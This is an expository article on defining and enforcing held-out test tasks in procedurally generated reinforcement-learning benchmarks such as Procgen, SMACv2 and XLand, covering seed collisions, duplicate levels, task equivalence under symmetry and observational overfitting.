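# Keeping test tasks unseen in procedurally generated reinforcement-learning environments

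## Generated tasks and held-out tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts inside an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and sometimes collects a reward, a number that measures success. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

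For years, most researchers tested an agent in the same environment they had trained it in. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) objected that this practice gives little insight into whether an agent can generalise, because agents that have mastered ten levels of a game often fail badly at the eleventh. They proposed generating levels with a program, then training on some and testing on others. Researchers call the tasks they reserve for testing held-out tasks. Keeping these tasks out of training is hard because a program that generates tasks at random can produce the same task twice, or produce it again with the colours swapped or the map turned on its side. Researchers have to decide which of these count as tasks the agent has already seen.

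### A family of tasks

The standard mathematical model of a single task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to a whole family of tasks. They had websites in mind, where visitors of different ages, in different places and on different devices respond differently to the same pages. In one line, the family is

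(C, S, A, M(c))

Here C is the set of contexts, S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and M is a function that maps each context c to a Markov decision process. These processes share the same states and actions, but may differ in their rewards, in how the environment responds to an action, and in where an episode starts. The context stays fixed throughout an episode. In the website example, c is the visitor, and in a generated video game, it is the number that selects the level.

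*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this model to define the field's usual terms. It defines a generalisation problem as a choice of two subsets of C, one for training and one for testing. The test is "zero-shot", meaning the agent does no further training on the test tasks.

M assigns each context exactly one task, but it can assign the same task to two contexts, so two sets of contexts with no members in common can still contain identical tasks. Kirk and colleagues also don't require the training and test sets to be separate. In their running example, the game suite Procgen, the agent trains on 200 levels and is tested on the full range of levels, including those 200. This overlap hardly affects the score when the full range is vast, but the experimenter must still define "held out" because the formal definition of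 the problem does not.

### A generator in miniature

In procedural generation, a program called the generator creates tasks according to rules, instead of a person designing each one by hand. The generator makes its choices using pseudo-random numbers, which look random but are determined entirely by a starting number called the seed. The same seed with the same settings always produces the same task.

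Take a toy generator that works on a grid of five cells by five. It puts the agent in the centre, places four walls in other cells, drops a red, a green and a blue object into three of the cells that remain, and picks one of the three colours as the goal. The agent sees the whole grid and the name of the goal colour. It earns a reward of 1 for stepping onto the object of that colour, which ends the episode, and nothing if it has not arrived within twenty moves. Suppose seed 17 gives this task, where # is a wall and A is the agent:

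```
. # . . R
. . . # .
G . A . .
. # . . .
. . B # .
```

goal: reach red
```

There are 10,626 ways to place the walls, then 6,840 ways to place the objects, and three possible goals, which makes 218,045,520 tasks. A few are impossible because four walls can box the agent in. A generator's support is the set of all tasks it can produce with probability above zero, so the toy generator's support is these 218 million tasks.

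Kirk and colleagues distinguish black-box generators, where the user chooses only a seed, from controllable ones, where the user can directly set underlying quantities such as the number of walls or the goal colour in the toy case. With a black-box generator, they argue, researchers can only choose whether to train on one seed, a small set, or all but a few held out for testing. They regard the last option as a weak test of generalisation that checks for little beyond memorisation. They add that it is hard to confirm that a black-box test task combines features in a new way, since users can't tell from the seed what a task contains. They recommend combining random generation, for variety, with direct control over the features under study.

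### What a score on training tasks cannot show

Suppose an agent trains on seed 17 alone. A policy that plays right, right, up, up whatever it observes will earn the full reward, and so will a policy that finds the object of the goal colour and works out a path to it. Policies that act alike on every training task earn the same training score, so testing on those tasks cannot show how differently they would act on others. With 200 training tasks, a policy could still earn the full reward by memorising 200 routes.

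In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on just one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level. On other levels, they often did worse than a policy that pressed buttons at random. This failure is called overfitting, which means that the policy fits its particular training tasks at the expense of anything more general.

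The number of training tasks needed to limit overfitting evidently depends on the game and the agent, so a large training set does not remove the need for a held-out test. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, and there was still some overfitting at 16,000. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turns the dungeon game NetHack into a test bed, the gap between training scores and scores on 100 held-out seeds became narrow at about 1,000 training seeds.

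The usual summary of such a test is the generalisation gap, the score on training tasks minus the score on held-out tasks. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly on both sets of tasks, and they advise reporting the gap alongside the test score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, also measures a random policy on the same levels as a reference point. In one game, heist, longer training raised the agent's score on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but did not change its score on held-out levels.

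### Training, validation and test sets

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide their tasks into three sets. The agent learns from the training set, where its rewards change the policy. Researchers use the validation set to make choices, such as which of several agents to keep, how large to make the neural network or when to stop training. The policy does not learn from validation tasks directly, but these choices favour agents that happen to do well on them, so the chosen agent's validation score tends to overstate how well it performs on new tasks. Researchers therefore measure the finished agent on a test set, which they use for neither training nor these choices.

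In ordinary machine learning, the training, validation and test sets are finite lists that researchers can compare after the fact. A reinforcement-learning agent may instead train on new tasks that a generator produces as training goes on, so there is no finished training list to compare with the other two sets. The practical approach is to fix the validation and test sets in advance and check each training task against them as it appears, which requires a rule for when two tasks match.

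### Four senses of "unseen"

Suppose another seed of the toy generator, seed 90, gives this task:

```
B . . # .
. # . . .
. . A . G
. . . # .
. # R . .
```

goal: reach blue
```

This task mirrors the one from seed 17 and swaps red and blue, both on the grid and in the goal. Its solution is also mirrored (left, left, up, up). Whether an agent trained only on seed 17 has "seen" this task depends on which of four meanings of "seen" is used.

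- The task comes from a new seed. Seed 90 qualifies, and so would any seed other than 17, even one that happened to yield exactly the same grid and goal as seed 17.
- The task is not identical to any training task. The comparison is now between the grids and goals themselves, and the task from seed 90 still qualifies, because its walls, objects and goal all differ from those of seed 17.
- The task is not equivalent to any training task under a symmetry, that is, under a change of colours, names or orientation that leaves the structure alone. If mirror images and exchanges of colour count as symmetries, the task from seed 90 fails.
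- The task lies outside the training generator's support. The task from seed 90 fails here as well, whereas a grid with six walls or a purple object would qualify.

A test task that is not equivalent to any training task is also not identical to one, and it must come from a new seed, because a repeated seed repeats the task. Being outside the training generator's support does not fit into this order, because a task outside the support can still be equivalent to a training task. If the training generator never picks blue as the goal, the task from seed 90, which has a blue goal, is outside its support. But it is still the task from seed 17 with the colours exchanged and the map reversed.

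A test task should be called outside the support only if the generator could not produce it even before filtering. The six-wall grid qualifies, because no seed of the toy generator can produce it. If the label referred to the filtered training stream instead, it would apply to every held-out task, since the filter removes them all, and would not distinguish one from another. Tests outside the generator's support can be much harder. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes a simulated arena for tests borrowed from animal psychology, an agent trained on many variations of a two-by-two maze performed considerably worse on three-by-three mazes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers who train agents to run communication networks to hold out whole kinds of situation, such as link failures and high-load days, as well as seeds.

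Researchers have differed on how distinct a test task must be from the training tasks to count as unseen. For DeepMind's XLand, a space of generated three-dimensional games, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) rejected any training game that could be recoloured to match a held-out game. This filter accounted for symmetry in one part of the task, the game. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents in grid worlds, initially evaluated agents on transposed grids, with rows and columns exchanged, but later dropped these grids to capture the generalisation gap better.

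The choice can change the answer a great deal, as the toy generator shows. Suppose its seeds are the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, spread evenly over the 218 million tasks, or about twenty seeds per task. Suppose also that an agent trains on 2 million randomly seeded tasks, roughly the number of levels that the CoinRun agent with the unlimited supply encountered. The chance that training used a given test seed is then about 0.05%, and the chance that it included an identical task is about 0.9%. Nearly every task has 48 equivalent versions, because a square grid has eight orientations, counting mirror images, and three colours have six arrangements. The chance that training included at least one of these versions is about 36%.

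The loosest of these standards, a new seed, is still in use. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes training each grid-world agent on one environment and testing it on 1,000 others, using different seeds to keep the test environments out of training.

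## Why different seeds are not enough

Most researchers hold out generated tasks by training on some seeds, say 0 to 499, and testing on the others. This takes little work, because nobody has to store or inspect the levels, and anyone can rebuild both sets from two ranges of numbers. Researchers were already testing on held-out random levels by 2016, when *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* trained agents on 1,000 random mazes and tested them on 1,000 new mazes of the same sizes and 1,000 larger ones.

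Dividing the seeds does not reliably divide the tasks, because two seeds can produce the same one.

### How several seeds produce one task

A finished task rarely shows every random choice that produced it. The toy generator can place its four walls one after another in 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 255,024 ways. The finished grid does not show the order in which they were placed, so 24 different orders produce each arrangement, and there are only 10,626 distinct arrangements.

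Repeats are unavoidable when a generator has more seeds than tasks. The generators in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* can make around 10^8 different levels per game at low difficulty and around 10^24 at high difficulty. With 32-bit seeds, as in the toy example, each easy level would have about 43 seeds on average. Most hard levels could never appear, because there would be far more levels than seeds.

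The same contrast appears within a single game, RandomMazes, on which Cobbe and colleagues tested agents. Its square mazes range in size from 3 to 25. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring rooms and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose removal would create a loop. For a maze of three rooms by three, it can produce only 192 layouts. If the stated size counts rooms and every whole number is equally likely, a training set of 16,000 mazes contains about 700 of this size, enough to cover nearly all 192 layouts. About one test maze in 23 would then have a layout that the agent had seen in training, though perhaps with the goal in another place.

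Many generators also throw away some of their random draws. *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution* (2021) describes one that takes a seed between 1 and 9,999 and scatters rocks over a map of 15 by 15 cells. It fills in free cells that have many rocks around them, then checks that a player could walk from any free cell to any other. If the map fails, the generator scatters the rocks again. It keeps nothing from the rejected map, so a seed that succeeds at the second attempt can produce the same map as a seed that succeeds at the first. The filling step can also turn two different scatters into the same map, for example when they differ only in one free cell deep inside a cluster of rocks.

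Other choices appear in the finished task but don't affect play. Procgen's generators choose backgrounds and artwork as well as layouts, and in the game Ninja they sometimes add superfluous platforms. Two seeds can therefore produce the same route and obstacles with different scenery. Comparing the screens would count these as two tasks, even though the player has to do the same thing in both.

Repeats are probably most common among small, easy levels, because the generator has the fewest choices when making them. CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections a level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues noted that with 2^32 seeds "collisions are unlikely", which is true of the seeds themselves. If the test seeds came from the same range, only about five of the 10,000 test episodes would reuse any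 of the roughly 2 million seeds from unlimited training. Levels could repeat more often than seeds, depending on how many different levels the generator can make at each difficulty.

### What an agent gains from a repeated level

A repeated level distorts a test only if the agent does better on it than on a new one. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an agent can memorise. The agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The highest possible total reward was 2.1 in every maze. A seed determined each maze, and the researchers drew separate pools of seeds for training and testing. During training, a separate process repeatedly copied the latest policy and ran it on the test mazes, but none of this play was used for learning.

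They then made the training rewards random. In the most extreme version, each object's reward changed sign with probability one half. The seed fixed these changes, so a maze had the same rewards each time the agent met it. The test mazes kept their original rewards. The agent could not learn from the training mazes which objects were good in general, so it could only get a high training score by memorising individual mazes. The table gives average rewards for the three best agents at each setting. These agents used a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images and grids.

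| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random signs: training | Random signs: test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With random signs and 1,000 training mazes, the agents scored 2.0 on the training mazes and −0.1 on new ones. A test maze that repeated a training maze would have earned them almost the full reward, although they had learned nothing useful about mazes in general. With 10,000 training mazes, the network could no longer memorise everything, but the difference between training and test scores was still 1.3.

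How much an agent can memorise depends on the network and the task. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar test with random rewards. In one experiment, the network could not memorise the random rewards even with only 100 training seeds, but it kept learning from the remaining true rewards until the experimenters replaced them all.

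With ordinary rewards, agents memorise some things and learn others that carry over to new levels. The CoinRun study measured this mixture across many training set sizes. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced their basic network with a larger one called IMPALA, test scores improved at nearly every size. The same network with an added memory needed far more levels to generalise in RandomMazes. The figures below are percentages of levels solved.

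| Training levels | CoinRun: training | CoinRun: test | RandomMazes: training | RandomMazes: test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 74.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The gap in RandomMazes was still almost 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed only at around 128,000. Any help the agents got from repeated small mazes was too little to hide the overfitting. This is plausible, since small mazes make up a small share of the test and are probably ones an agent would solve anyway.

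### Procgen

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The games include mazes, platform games, shooting games and a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. In every game the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions, so one training program can serve the whole suite. Each game has a hard and an easy setting. To measure generalisation on the hard setting, the researchers train an agent on 500 levels of one game for 200 million steps. For the easy setting they recommend 200 levels and 25 million steps, which takes about an eighth of the computing power. In both cases they test the agent on the full distribution of levels.

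They chose 500 levels after training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000, because generalisation began to appear near that point. In almost every game the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

In many Procgen games, the training score fell at first as the training set grew, then rose again beyond a certain size. The fall was expected because a larger set is harder to memorise, but the later rise was less expected. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level. The training score there fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then climbed to 15.2 with 409,600. The test score rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. They attribute the rise in training score to large sets containing levels of every difficulty, which lets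 the agent learn skills on the easier levels that help it with the harder ones. Procgen also provides evidence from training on a single level. In eight of its games, an agent trained only on one difficult level, picked by hand, had earned no reward after 200 million steps.

The full distribution includes the training levels, which is harmless when there are many possible seeds. If Procgen draws from 2^32 seeds, as CoinRun did, an agent trained on 500 levels would see a training seed in about one test episode in 8.6 million. The overlap would matter with fewer seeds, such as the rock-map generator's 9,999. At fixed settings, an agent trained on 500 of those seeds and tested on all of them would repeat a training seed in about one episode in 20, which would raise its test score by about 5% of the generalisation gap. This calculation counts only repeated seeds, and any identical levels generated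 from different seeds would add to the overlap.

### Seed splits in recent work

Researchers still use Procgen in this way, but they disagree about what a new seed represents. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, trained an agent on 200 seeds from each of 12 games. They tested it on those seeds, on new seeds of the same games, and on the other four games. They say that changing the seed gives varied views of "the same underlying task". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, count each level of a game as a separate task. They train on 400 tasks and test on 20 unseen ones in each of three Procgen games, and do the same for six kinds of puzzle in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. A good score on new seeds is evidence of generalising to new tasks only if each level counts as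 a separate task; otherwise, it is evidence of generalising to new versions of a familiar one.

The Minigrid puzzles are small enough that repeats are a practical concern. In SimpleCrossingS9N3, the agent has to reach a goal on the other side of a few walls. Suppose the open floor is seven cells by seven, and the generator builds three walls, each with one gap, choosing from three possible rows and three possible columns. There are 20 ways to choose the walls and at most 343 ways to place the gaps, so there are at most 6,860 layouts. Training layouts from 400 random seeds would cover about 6% of these, so about one of the 20 test puzzles would probably be a copy of a training layout.

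When there are few enough tasks to list, researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the list between training and testing. Schmied and colleagues did this for Dark-Room, a game in which the agent searches an empty room for an invisible goal. A room of 10 by 10 cells has 100 possible goals, and they assigned 80 to training and 20 to testing, so no test goal could appear in training. A variant with a hidden key and a hidden door has 10,000 possible tasks, which a computer can still list easily. Their larger game, Maze-Runner, has too many possible mazes to list in practice. For that game, they generated 100 mazes for training and 20 for testing, each 15 by 15 cells. The agent's average reward was 0.65 on the training mazes and 0.4 on the test mazes.

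People who study level generators, rather than the agents that play the levels, do count duplicates. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) reports how many duplicate levels each generator produces and the average share of tiles that differ between two levels. It also counts how many different solutions the levels have, since levels that look different may need the same moves, but notes that this count is an imperfect measure on its own. These figures describe a generator's output rather than the overlap between a training set and a test set, but counting duplicates across both sets together would reveal any exact copies.

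### When every episode starts the same way

With too little variety, an agent can succeed without using its observations. If every episode starts from the same state and an action taken in a given state always has the same result, some fixed list of actions does as well as any policy. Researchers call a policy that plays back a fixed list open-loop, and one that responds to its observations closed-loop.

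Open-loop play can be very effective. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues recall that Brute, an algorithm that searches for good lists of actions, beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. A common remedy is to add noise, for example by making the environment repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. This defeats Brute, because after one wrong move the rest of the list no longer fits the state of the game. Noise did not expose the agents that had memorised mazes. They still scored well on their training mazes when the researchers added repeated actions or random starting positions, although they did badly on the test mazes. Their policies responded to observations and could recover from small disturbances in a maze they knew.

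Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues imitated the Atari arrangement in Procgen. Every episode began on the same level, and the agent moved on to the next level in a fixed sequence each time it succeeded. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. They also trained a policy with its observations blanked out, to find the score an agent could get without seeing anything. On the hard setting, this was about 5 out of 10 in CoinRun and 4 out of 10 in the maze game, so a blind policy can earn some reward even when the levels vary.

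The clearest case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of agents fights a battle in StarCraft II, each controlling one unit. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) listed randomness among SMAC's features, because the enemy behaves differently from one run to the next. But each of the 14 scenarios always used the same units in the same starting positions. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested in *SMACv2* whether the remaining randomness was enough to make agents rely on observing the battle. They used two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number.

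With MAPPO, the blind policies did as well as sighted ones in several scenarios. The blind policies failed under both algorithms in only four scenarios. The researchers also tried to predict the value, or expected future reward, that the network of normally trained QMIX agents assigned to each situation. When they hid every feature of the battle and left only the time step, the typical error peaked at about 15% of the average value and was between 5% and 10% for most of an episode.

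Their replacement, SMACv2, generates a new battle for each episode. It draws each unit's type at random and varies the starting positions, with the enemy sometimes mirroring the team's positions and sometimes surrounding the team. A blind policy failed to learn any of the new maps well, including maps on which sighted agents won often. The original SMAC is still in use. *STAIRS-Former* (2026), for example, evaluates its agents on SMAC and adds SMACv2 as a supplementary test.

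SMACv2 forces agents to use their observations, but it does not set any battles aside for testing. Each scenario has only three unit types, drawn with the same probabilities in training and testing. A team of five can therefore have just 21 line-ups, and a team of 20 only 231. An agent will soon have trained with most of the line-ups it meets in the test, so test battles differ from training battles mainly in where the units stand.

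## When two tasks are the same task

Two SMACv2 battles can have the same line-ups and differ only in where one soldier stands. Whether the second is new to an agent that has fought the first depends on what counts as the same task, so a program that filters out duplicates needs an exact definition of "same".

### From matching text to matching processes

Under the narrowest definition, two tasks are the same only if the generator's descriptions of them are identical. This misses duplicates whenever one task has several descriptions. The toy generator would have this problem if it recorded its walls in the order it placed them. Sorting the walls would solve it, but goals are harder to standardize. In XLand, a goal is a logical formula that joins statements such as "the player is holding a purple sphere" with "and", "or" and "not". Stooke and colleagues give the example of one player whose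 goal is to see a purple sphere or not see one, and another whose goal is to hold a yellow cube or not hold one. The formulas mention different objects, yet both give a reward at every moment of the game.

A broader definition compares reward functions, so two goals match if they give the same reward in every possible state. Stooke and colleagues turn this into a distance. They take all the combinations of true and false statements that can occur in the simulation and measure the fraction in which one goal gives a reward and the other does not. A distance of zero means the reward functions are the same. Counting only combinations that can occur matters for goals such as "reach red" and "reach red while not standing on blue" in the toy generator. Their formulas differ, but they always give the same reward because two objects never share a cell. For the tasks to match, the grids must also be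 the same.

The broadest of the three definitions ignores names altogether. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, call two decision processes isomorphic if their states pair off one to one, and the actions in each pair of states do too, in such a way that transitions and rewards agree. Write f(s) for the partner of state s, and g_s(a) for the partner of action a in that state. The conditions are

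P(s, a, s′) = P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′))

R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a))

Here P is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, R is the expected reward, and P′ and R′ are the same quantities in the other process. The toy tasks from seeds 17 and 90 meet both conditions when we pair each cell with its mirror image, swap "left" and "right", and leave "up" and "down" unchanged.

Ravindran and Barto define Markov decision processes without a starting state, so a duplicate filter must also check that the starting states correspond. Otherwise, it would count two tasks that start the agent at opposite ends of the same maze as one. In the toy example, the agent always starts in the centre, which stays in place when the grid is rotated, so rotated copies meet this condition.

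Isomorphic tasks have the same solution, apart from the names of their states and actions. The proof works backwards from the end of an episode. With one move left, paired actions are worth the same because they give the same reward. With two moves left, paired actions give the same reward now and lead, with the same probabilities, to paired states that are worth the same. The argument repeats for any number of moves, so the best action in one task is paired with the best action in the other.

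### Looser standards

Ravindran and Barto mainly wanted to shrink a single problem, so they allowed several of its states to match one state in the smaller problem. They call this looser matching a homomorphism. One of their examples is a grid of 25 cells with the goal in the north-east corner. Moving east from a cell is as good as moving north from its reflection in the diagonal through the goal. Merging each cell with its reflection leaves 15 states, and a solution to the smaller problem can be translated back into a solution to the original.

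*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) had already presented an algorithm for merging states. The algorithm compared actions by name, so it could not merge the reflected cells, where "east" must match "north". Givan, Dean and Greig later restated the approach using stochastic bisimulation, a relation they adapted from the theory of concurrent programs. According to Ravindran and Barto, a bisimulation exists between two processes exactly when both reduce to the same smallest process.

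Bisimulation is a looser standard than isomorphism, since the two processes need not have the same number of states. Suppose every cell in the top row of a grid is a goal. Only the distance to the top matters, so the grid reduces to a single column, and a grid of the same height but ten times the width reduces to the same column. A filter based on bisimulation would reject the wide grid as a copy of the narrow one. This seems too strict for an agent that learns from images, because it might well perform poorly on the wide grid.

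Some plausible standards are also too loose because they ignore an agent's ability to respond to what it observes. Suppose two tasks count as the same whenever every fixed list of actions earns the same rewards in both. In one task, the agent's first move takes it at random to a red room or a blue room, and the prize is on the left in the red room and on the right in the blue one. In the other task, there is only one room, and the prize is equally likely to be on either side. Any fixed list of actions wins half the time in both tasks, so this standard counts them as the same. But an agent that looks at the room wins every time in the first task and half the time in the second. Ravindran and Barto reject this standard because what matters is whether policies are equivalent, and a policy can respond to what happens. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially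 Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare bisimulation with a similar standard based on sequences of observations, and find that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

Exact matching is also fragile, since a slight change in friction would break it. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) notes that researchers have since developed approximate versions of both homomorphism and bisimulation. These approximate versions are harder to compute with. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two processes are equivalent, but prove that finding the smallest process approximately equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Even the efficient algorithm is of limited use for large simulated games, because they have far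 too many states to list. Researchers usually have to compare the short descriptions that generators work with, and decide in advance which changes to a description leave the task the same.

### Groups and orbits

Those changes should form a group in the mathematical sense. A group includes the change that does nothing and a way to undo each change, and making two of its changes in a row has the same effect as making a single change in the group. These rules ensure that if task A matches task B, then B matches A, and that if B also matches C, then A matches C.

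The orbit of a task is the set of all versions that the group can produce from it. Its stabiliser is the set of changes that leave it exactly as it was. A task with a large stabiliser has a small orbit, because many of the changes have no effect on it:

size of orbit = size of group ÷ size of stabiliser

A formula known as Burnside's lemma gives the number of orbits, which is the number of tasks that are truly different under the group. For each change in the group, count the tasks that it leaves unchanged, and then take the average of these counts:

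number of orbits = (sum of the counts) ÷ (size of group)

This works because the same sum can be counted task by task, with each task contributing the size of its stabiliser. In an orbit of k tasks, each stabiliser has 1/k as many members as the group, so the whole orbit contributes the size of the group. Dividing the sum by the size of the group therefore gives the number of orbits.

The toy generator's 48 combinations of orientation and colour arrangement form a group. The combination that changes nothing preserves all 218,045,520 tasks. Any other combination can preserve a task only if it keeps the goal colour the same, and so keeps the goal object in its cell. Rotations move every cell except the centre, where the agent stands, so they preserve no tasks. Exchanging colours without moving anything preserves none either. Each of the four reflections preserves a total of 18,360 tasks across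 all the possible colour exchanges. The number of orbits is therefore (218,045,520 + 4 × 18,360) ÷ 48 = 4,544,145, which is how many different tasks the generator has if orientation and colour don't count.

### A pyramid near a sphere

The result depends on which changes the group contains, even when all of them are colour changes. For example, the goal "a pyramid is near a sphere" has 3 × 3 = 9 versions if each object can be black, purple or yellow.

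Suppose that pyramids and spheres can change colour separately. There are six ways to rearrange the pyramid colours and six ways to rearrange the sphere colours, so the group has 36 members. Any of the nine versions can become any other, so they form a single orbit. The stabiliser of "a black pyramid is near a purple sphere" has four members, because purple and yellow pyramids can either swap colours or keep them, and so can black and yellow spheres. This confirms that the orbit has 36 ÷ 4 = 9 members.

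Now suppose that one rearrangement has to apply to every object. If black becomes purple, it does so for pyramids and spheres alike. The group has only six members:

| Change of colours | How many such changes | Versions each leaves unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| Two colours trade places | 3 | 1 |
| All three colours move round | 2 | 0 |

Swapping two colours leaves only one version unchanged, the one in which both objects have the third colour. Burnside's formula gives (9 + 3) ÷ 6 = 2 orbits. One contains the three versions in which the objects have the same colour, and the other contains the six in which their colours differ.

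If the test includes "a black pyramid is near a black sphere", the choice of group determines whether the agent may train on "a black pyramid is near a purple sphere". Rearranging colours separately for each object makes sense if colour is only part of an object's name, but not if the relation between colours matters. For example, separate rearrangements can destroy the goal "stand next to two objects of the same colour", which a single rearrangement for all objects preserves.

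### The argument for rejecting recoloured copies

The usual case for removing recoloured copies of test tasks from training has three premises:

- Recolouring a task keeps its solution.
- An agent that has learned the solution can apply it to the recoloured task.
- A test on new tasks should not give credit for doing so.

If all three premises hold, training on a recoloured test task gives the agent an unearned advantage. This reasoning would support a rule like XLand's, but each premise needs some qualification.

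Recolouring a task preserves its solution only if the change applies to everything the colours affect. In the toy task from seed 17, swapping red and blue in both the grid and the goal leaves the solution as right, right, up, up. Swapping them only in the goal sends the agent to the blue object, and the solution becomes down, down. For the two tasks to be equally hard, the colours must also be equally easy to work with. Stooke and colleagues assume that object colours have a "negligible effect" on how hard an XLand task is. This is plausible, but their generator also varies the hue of the lighting, and a tint could make some colours harder to tell apart than others.

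Changes of orientation need more care because they can change which action is correct. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that flipping an agent's observation reverses the rewards for moving left and right. The mirror image has the same solution only if the actions are flipped too. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the example of CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The task is symmetrical about a vertical line, so if the picture is reversed, a push to the left has to become a push to the right.

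Some changes alter the task even when the actions are renamed to match, and which changes do so may depend on the game. Turning a platform game upside down makes the player fall towards the ceiling, and renaming the buttons doesn't correct that. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that training on rotated images helps in the Procgen game CaveFlyer but is "often destructive in other games". CaveFlyer's player steers a spaceship by turning it and thrusting forwards or backwards, so the right action probably stays the same when the whole picture is rotated.

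### Agents that depend on appearance

The premise that an agent can apply its solution to a recoloured task is the weakest of the three. The agent's policy would succeed if it were translated to the new colours, but nothing in ordinary training makes the agent translate it. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the standard method of storing a separate value for every state treats matching states as unrelated, even when their rewards and transitions are identical after relabelling. An agent that learns this way must learn the recoloured task from scratch.

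Neural networks can share what they learn between similar inputs, but they may do so based on the wrong features. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) names one form of this problem, in which an agent overfits to features of its observations that have no bearing on how the environment works. Its experiments isolate the problem by keeping the underlying process fixed and changing only what the agent observes. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this set-up as combining useful features with purely decorative ones that differ between versions of the environment. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only in appearance, so any drop in score is a failure to apply a known solution when the appearance changes.

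The 2019 paper also proves that the drop is unavoidable in one simple case, a one-step version of a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In this case, a policy that starts with random weights and learns by gradient descent must have a generalisation gap. A likely reason is that training adjusts only the weights that affect the agent's actions on the training observations. The other weights keep their random starting values and affect its actions when new decoration appears.

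Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show how arbitrary an agent's use of colour can be. They followed up an experiment in which Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in Procgen mazes, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually went for the gem, as if it had learned to look for yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the mazes to a fixed five-by-five size and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random training seed. Most of them also strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

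This happens because an image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grids, so an agent could find its yellow line in either. When the researchers made the background black and offered a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Each agent had come to rely on one grid by chance, and which one it was made no difference during training.

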